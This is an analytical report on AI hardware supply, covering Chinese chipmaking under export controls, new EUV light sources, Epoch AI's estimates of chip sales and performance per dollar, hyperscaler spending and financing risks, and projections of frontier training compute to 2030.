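Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Huawei designs AI accelerators and phone processors but cannot use TSMC for its most advanced chips, so it relies on SMIC, China's largest foundry. LaPedus reports that SMIC's best process in production is 7 nm, which TSMC reached in 2018, and that its 5 nm process is still in development. SMIC makes these chips with DUV machines and multiple exposures, which Deloitte describes as effective but much slower and more expensive.

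Huawei nevertheless says that by 2031 its chips will have a transistor density equivalent to 1.4 nm. He Tingbo, who heads its chip business, presented two ideas for getting there. Tau scaling, named after the Greek letter engineers use for delay, means making signals arrive sooner instead of making transistors smaller. The delay along a plain wire is its resistance times its capacitance, and both grow with length, so halving the length cuts the delay to a quarter. (The real gain would be smaller because designers already break up long wires with amplifiers.) LogicFolding shortens the wires by dividing a processor's circuits between two or more stacked layers, so that parts that have to communicate quickly sit on top of each other.

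Chipmakers already stack dies, but they usually join blocks that each work on their own. Huawei would run the most time-critical paths of a single processor up and down through the stack. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told LaPedus that the execution was new but the concepts mostly were not, and that the result might be good enough without being the best in its class. He thinks heat is the main reason others rarely stack logic. He also called the plan a warning to Western design-software companies, which he thinks have been moving in the same direction more slowly.

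The "1.4 nm" label leaves out most of the cost. TSMC's A14 has about four times the transistor density of its 7 nm process, so Huawei could match it per square millimetre of package by stacking four layers of 7 nm logic. It would need four times as much processed silicon as A14 for the same number of transistors, made on slower lines, and the stack would be hard to cool. If SMIC's 5 nm process works, two or three layers might be enough, but Huawei would still need more wafers than TSMC for the same number of transistors.

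SMIC publishes no yields for this work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's AI processors had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year before, and that Huawei planned to make about 400,000 processors that year. The simple yield formula gives 45% for an 8 cm² die at a defect density of 0.1 per cm², so 40% is tolerable for a large die. The planned volume was small next to Nvidia's millions, and the chips were slower than Nvidia's.

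Patel doubts that large numbers of older chips can make up the difference. A model that fits on a few Rubin GPUs has to be spread over many more 7 nm chips, and data moves between chips perhaps a tenth as fast as within one. Huawei reduces the problem by putting two dies in each package, but Nvidia can do the same with better dies.

All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allied governments 150 days to match American export rules. If they refused, the United States would impose its own limits, including on servicing machines already in China. Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026) reports Fouquet's warning that tighter controls would push China to develop rival technology faster. He has an interest in saying so, since the bill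 could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, according to JPMorgan. But China is already trying to develop its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had made no working chips. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be able to make many of them.

### New sources of light

Two American start-ups want to replace ASML's tin droplets with a particle accelerator. xLight is developing a free-electron laser, which sends electrons at nearly the speed of light between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons wiggle and give off light with a wavelength of

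λ = (d / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where d is the distance over which the magnets repeat, K measures their strength and γ is the electrons' energy as a multiple of their energy at rest. With d = 3 cm and K = 1, light of 13.5 nm needs γ of about 1,300, or 660 million electronvolts. This takes an accelerator tens of metres long, so the idea is to put it outside the clean room and feed several lithography machines from it.

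xLight raised $40 million in 2025, and in December of that year the US Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, chairs its board. Physicists have run free-electron lasers at these wavelengths for years, but nobody has yet used one to make chips in a factory. xLight hopes to process its first wafers by 2028.

Substrate, in San Francisco, is more ambitious. It uses an accelerator to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and wants to build the whole lithography machine and then run its own fabs. It raised $100 million in October 2025 at a valuation of more than $1 billion, and published images of test patterns with features about 12 nm wide. The images show that its light can draw fine lines, but not that it can do so at the speed a fab needs, with very few flaws and with layers that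 line up within a few nanometres. Substrate, too, is aiming for 2028.

xLight's source would still need ASML's mirrors and stages, so it could not increase the number of machines. It could make each one faster. At 75 wafers an hour a wafer takes 48 seconds. The advertised 230 an hour means 16 seconds, so moving and aligning the wafer must take less than that, and if weak light explains the rest, exposure takes more than 32 seconds. Doubling the light would cut the total to 32 seconds or less, which raises output by at least half and reduces Patel's 3.4 machines per gigawatt to about 2.3.

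ASML is also working to raise the power of its existing tin source from about 500 watts to 1,000. Sterling reports that ASML therefore sees no reason to try the free-electron laser that Musk favours. The company has an interest in its own design, but it also has hundreds of machines in fabs that it can upgrade. Its first working EUV machines took five to seven years to reach mass production. If either start-up makes its first wafers in 2028 and moves at the same pace, it will reach volume production between 2033 and 2035.

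## Is AI hardware improving faster, and what can forecasts assume?

Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power are still growing very fast, though more slowly than in 2023. It also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power each year, but it is unclear whether this rate of improvement is faster than before the boom.

### The quantity sold

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

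Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The 90% intervals for most estimates span a factor of about two, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Growth rates are more reliable than totals because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. The data exclude Cerebras, Groq, and Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips, and they include chips that customers have received but not yet installed.

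Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock of computing power had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, an average that includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly figure, published in November 2026, at 2.6 times.

Sales may have slowed further this year, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July, so any slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the next three months. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. In the first quarter of 2023, the entire industry sold the equivalent of only about 130,000 H100s.

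### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measures quality by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It defines performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's measured performance. A line fitted through the 12 quarters from early 2023 to late 2025 rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

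Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, an H100 bought in early 2024 offered 0.89 times the performance per dollar. The first Blackwell system, the GB200, offered 1.72 times, and its successor, the GB300, about 2.3 times. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Within a generation, performance per dollar hardly changes because Nvidia rarely cuts prices by much. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

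The fitted rate depends on this shape. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a gain of about 2.5 times in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because performance per dollar dipped in 2023 and had made most of its gain by mid-2025.

Much of the late rise also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specifications list the GB300 as one and a half times as fast as the GB200 on 4-bit numbers but about the same speed on 8-bit numbers. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. If it were counted at its 8-bit speed, the gain between the first and last quarters would be about 31% a year. Companies that serve models in 4-bit form get the whole benefit, while those that train with 8-bit numbers get little.

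### Spending against quality

Epoch AI's table makes it possible to split the growth in computing power into two parts:

computing power sold = spending × performance per dollar

Spending was $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rise of 15.9 times. Average performance per dollar rose from 0.92 to 2.33, or 2.5 times. Computing power sold therefore rose about 40 times. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, which gives each one a share of the total:

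ln 15.9 / ln 40.3 = 2.77 / 3.70 ≈ 75%

Three-quarters of the growth came from more spending and a quarter from getting better chips for each dollar, but the split varied a great deal between shorter periods.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 2023 | 4.1 times | 0.98 times | 4.0 times | all of it |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 71% |
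| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 43% |

In 2025, better chips contributed more to the growth in computing power than extra spending did. But Blackwell replaced the H100 that year, and one such year is weak evidence about the next. Spending probably accounts for the larger share of growth again in 2026. The four largest cloud companies spent 84% more on capital projects in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. If their chip spending rose at the same rate while computing power grew 2.5 times, performance per dollar rose by about 36%, and spending accounted for two-thirds of the growth.

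### Whether 49% is an acceleration

The new estimate of a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimates, which range from about 30% to 37%, but it may not reflect an acceleration. The highest earlier estimate falls just inside the new interval, and the methods differ. The older estimates mostly compared chips at their launch prices, regardless of sales volume. The new one weights each chip by what buyers spent on it and covers less than three years.

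Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data but counts 32-bit operations. This understates what AI companies gained, because chip designers have put most of their effort into shorter number formats.

A longer comparison is more informative because it uses the same measure throughout. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Over nine years that is

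37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49

or 49% a year, the same as the rate since 2023. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the nine-year figure to 43%, which is still above the 31% that the same correction gives for the recent period. On this evidence, the boom has not made a dollar's worth of computing improve faster. It compares only two chips, though, and a different pair would give a somewhat different rate.

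Nvidia's profit margin is a further complication because it is part of the price buyers pay. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* puts its gross margin at about 75%, up from 60% in 2019. A product that costs $10,000 to make sells for $25,000 at a 60% margin and $40,000 at 75%. The higher margin raises the price by 60% with no change in the technology, which cancels more than a year of progress at the 49% rate. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is why Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3. Without the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, the average for late 2025 would be about 6% lower.

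For companies that rent chips, performance per dollar has recently fallen. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the rental price of an H100 rose by around 30% in a few months because customers could not get newer models. Rising memory prices could also reduce performance per dollar for companies that buy chips. The forecast increase in HBM4 prices would add at least $2,300 to the cost of making a Rubin GPU in 2027, which would raise its price by $9,200 at Nvidia's usual margin.

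Peak speed also doesn't reflect improvements in how well chips work together. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Running a large model for an agent depends heavily on memory and fast links between chips, both of which are much better in newer systems. Forecasts of AI services based only on peak speed may therefore be too low.

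### Where the gain per chip comes from

A Rubin GPU can do about 35 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, reaches about 2 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers, its fastest common format for AI. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of about 8 cm², while Rubin has 336 billion across two dies. These figures let us divide the 17.5-fold gain in speed into four factors.

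| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Silicon area, from one die to two | 2.0 |
| Transistors per square centimetre | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic per transistor, counted in bits | 2.1 |
| Shorter numbers, from 8 bits to 4 | 2.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, each factor contributes about a quarter of the gain. The new node accounts for most of the second row but not all. Even with a process from the same family, Blackwell fitted about 30% more transistors on each die than the H100. The third row covers design choices, higher clock speeds and more power. Nvidia gave more of the chip to multipliers for AI and less to other arithmetic.

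Without the switch to shorter numbers, the gain is about 8.8 times in four years, or 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip has grown roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015, so Rubin is close to that trend.

Gains from two of the four factors will be hard to repeat. Common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Extra silicon makes a chip faster but also more expensive, so it adds little to performance per dollar.

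Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Rubin has 4.8 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 8.8 times its bit-adjusted speed. Bandwidth mostly determines how quickly a large model writes an answer.

### More researchers for the same progress

AI companies' spending could speed up chip improvement by paying for more research, but the industry has needed more and more research to keep improving chips at the same rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) studied Moore's Law from 1971 to 2014. They estimated research effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year throughout, but by the end this took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

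The ratio of the two rates, 6.8 to 35, is about 0.2. In the simplest version of their model, research productivity is proportional to chip density raised to the power −0.2, so it halves after five doublings of density. If AI money suddenly doubled research effort, density would at first double about every year instead of every two. After about five years, research productivity would have halved, and density would again double every two years unless spending rose further.

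Real budgets probably buy less than this, because teams duplicate one another's work and new engineers take years to train. Density is already growing far more slowly than it did historically. TSMC's step from N2 to A14 adds only 6% to 8% a year, despite record spending. The study also ends well before the AI boom and measures only transistors, so it leaves out gains from packaging and design, which account for much of the recent progress.

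AI tools might change these numbers by automating some of the research. Chip layout is the best-known example. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021) trained a system to place blocks of memory and logic on a chip. The system took under six hours to do a task that can take engineers months, and Google used the layouts in its own TPUs.

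*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that simulated annealing, a much older technique, generally did better than Google's method in its tests. Google's researchers answered that the tests had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. The objection about training is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. But the dispute concerns the quality of one step, and both methods finish that step quickly.

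According to C.C. Wei, a chip for a new process takes about four years, with about 30 months for design and 18 more to reach volume production. Saving months on one step therefore does not shorten the whole project by much.

| What AI tools halve | Time saved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48 months |
| Physical layout, assumed to be a quarter of design time | about 4 months | 44 months |
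| All design work | 15 months | 33 months |

The scenario in the last row would matter a great deal, since designers could use a new node over a year sooner. It is less far-fetched than it was, because AI models now write much of the software in leading laboratories. But a fab would still need months to process the first wafers, and engineers would have to test them and correct mistakes.

The timing of Nvidia's chip generations is weak evidence that design is getting faster. Blackwell sales began nine quarters after H100 sales, and Rubin sales began about seven quarters after Blackwell's. Two intervals are too few to show a trend, and Nvidia's larger budget could explain the shorter one even if AI tools didn't help.

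### What companies have already committed

Forecasts to the end of 2027 are fairly safe because companies have already mostly arranged the buildings, power and factory space that chips for that year need. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, including chips and energy, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend considerably more next year. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest cloud companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, and 张 reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion.

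Planned sites suggest that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center will grow more slowly than it has recently. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which implies growth of about 2.2 times a year. Sites this large take about two years to build, so any rival to Hyperion in early 2028 should already be under construction, although an existing site could expand.

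The limits on output change over the decade. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, judges that chip production is now the limiting factor. Memory is the scarcest part for now. According to Longport's summary of his views, Dylan Patel sees clean rooms as the main problem in chipmaking this year and next, and equipment as the main problem later in the decade.

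### Who pays for it

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than their $542.9 billion of operating cash flow (the cash a company generates before investing). According to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), this had not happened before in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI had extended two trends, capital spending growing 70% a year and cash flow growing 23%, and predicted that quarterly spending would overtake cash flow at about this time.

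The companies have found the money partly by cutting share buybacks by 83% from a year earlier, to $13.6 billion. They are also raising capital, including $25 billion from Microsoft's October bond sale, its first in dollars since 2017. Microsoft is the strongest of the group, with $18.6 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter, whereas Amazon was $33.5 billion short.

The shortfall could get much larger in 2027. Cash flow of $542.9 billion over nine months suggests a total of around $730 billion for 2026, and growth of 23% would raise that to about $900 billion in 2027. The companies would then need $100 billion from other sources to spend $1 trillion, or $400 billion to spend $1.3 trillion. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) gives analysts' forecasts from July, which implied $1.57 of extra investment for every extra dollar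 of cash flow between 2025 and 2027.

On 26 November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing makes the financial system more fragile. It expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports, and is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that some private lenders have become choosier about which data centres they fund.

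A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies. That averages $1 trillion a year, which the largest companies may spend by themselves in 2027.

There are good reasons not to expect a collapse. All five companies are profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its working life. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Microsoft has $677 billion in contracted future sales. Meta holds over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). According to 张, S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

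This recovery depends on how long the hardware keeps earning money. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years. Epoch AI found that developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, though the chip can still be used to run models for users after that. The rise in H100 rents suggests that old chips hold their value during a shortage. In a glut, they would have to compete with new chips that do much more work for the same electricity.

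Investors are already nervous. Nvidia's shares touched $124.50 on 20 November, about half their high for the year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Part of that fall followed the brief departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, so doubts about AI spending may not explain the whole fall.

If spending fell, purchases of new computing power would fall by less, because chip prices would probably drop too. Suppose chip spending halved and Nvidia's margin went from 75% back to 60%. Each dollar would then buy 1.6 times as much, so buyers would get 0.5 × 1.6, or 80%, of the computing power they bought before. The total stock would keep growing as long as new chips added more computing power than was lost as old ones wore out. Supply would be lower in later years because companies would not have started some fabs and memory plants.

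### Three paths to 2030

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. The remaining factor of 1.4 is close to the yearly gain in performance per dollar. Projections to 2030 differ mainly in how long they assume training costs can keep rising at this rate.

These trends appear set to continue through 2030, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, and Epoch's overview of AI chips mentions projections of hundred-billion-dollar training runs by then. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, a $100 billion run in 2030 corresponds to one costing about $0.7 billion in 2026, which is plausible. The main assumption is that someone will pay for it, since a single run would cost twice the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on all its computing in 2026.

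Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a more cautious projection. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In its illustrative scenario, they start at 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's computing power instead grows 2.6-fold a year, the newer figure, they would reach 80% in little more than three years, in early 2029. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry, unless capital spending more than doubled every year.

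S&P's forecast implies that cloud companies will have to bring spending and cash flow back into line by 2029. In a simple version of that path, chip spending stays flat after 2026 while performance per dollar improves by 37% a year. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 52 million, with about 32 million sold that year. Annual sales would then be 44, 60, 82 and 113 million over the next four years, bringing the total to about 350 million by the end of 2030, nearly seven times the total at the end of 2026.

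The table compares the three paths over the four years from the end of 2026. For the second and third, it assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's computing power rises from about 31% to 80%, and that training runs keep using the same share of their computers.

| Path | Growth in frontier training compute, 2026–2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 625 times | 5 times |
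| 4 times a year for two years, then 2.5 times | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| Flat chip spending, rising share for the two labs | about 17 times | 2 times |

The first path requires more computing power than the industry can supply. If the world's computing power grew 2.5 times a year, it would rise about 39 times in those four years, and the two companies would need several times the world's total. A training run uses only part of a company's computers, so its computation can grow faster than the company's total for a while if it takes a larger share or runs longer. That may keep the fivefold trend going for another year or two, but not to 2030.

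Even the second path requires sales of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, they will have to spend 68% more each year, reaching $2.6 trillion in 2030. If it improves by 37% a year, they will have to spend about $4 trillion in 2030. Total AI investment worldwide in 2026, including buildings and power equipment, is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output.

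The supply of EUV machines sets a similar limit. Sales in 2030 would be about 100 times those of 2025, or roughly 1.3 billion H100-equivalents. A Rubin GPU counts as about nine H100s and needs 2.5 kilowatts of data-centre power, so Rubin systems with this much computing power would need about 360 gigawatts. Epoch AI says leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies about 29%. At the lower rate, chips sold in 2030 would need about 130 gigawatts. By Patel's estimate of machines per gigawatt, making them would take about 60% of the world's EUV machines in 2030, twice the share Enverus expects.

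Slower hardware progress would not slow progress in AI services proportionally, because software improves much faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. Hardware that improves by 49% a year accounts for only about a fifth of that decline on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from smaller and better models and more efficient software, although changes in companies' profit margins also affect prices.

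Forecasts can reasonably assume that the computing power sold will grow about 2.5 times in 2027, since companies have already ordered much of the equipment. From 2028, they should use a much wider range. Nine years of data support assuming that performance per dollar improves by 30% to 50% a year. Any faster growth in computing power has to come from spending, and a forecaster who assumes it should state how much must be spent each year and who is likely to pay.
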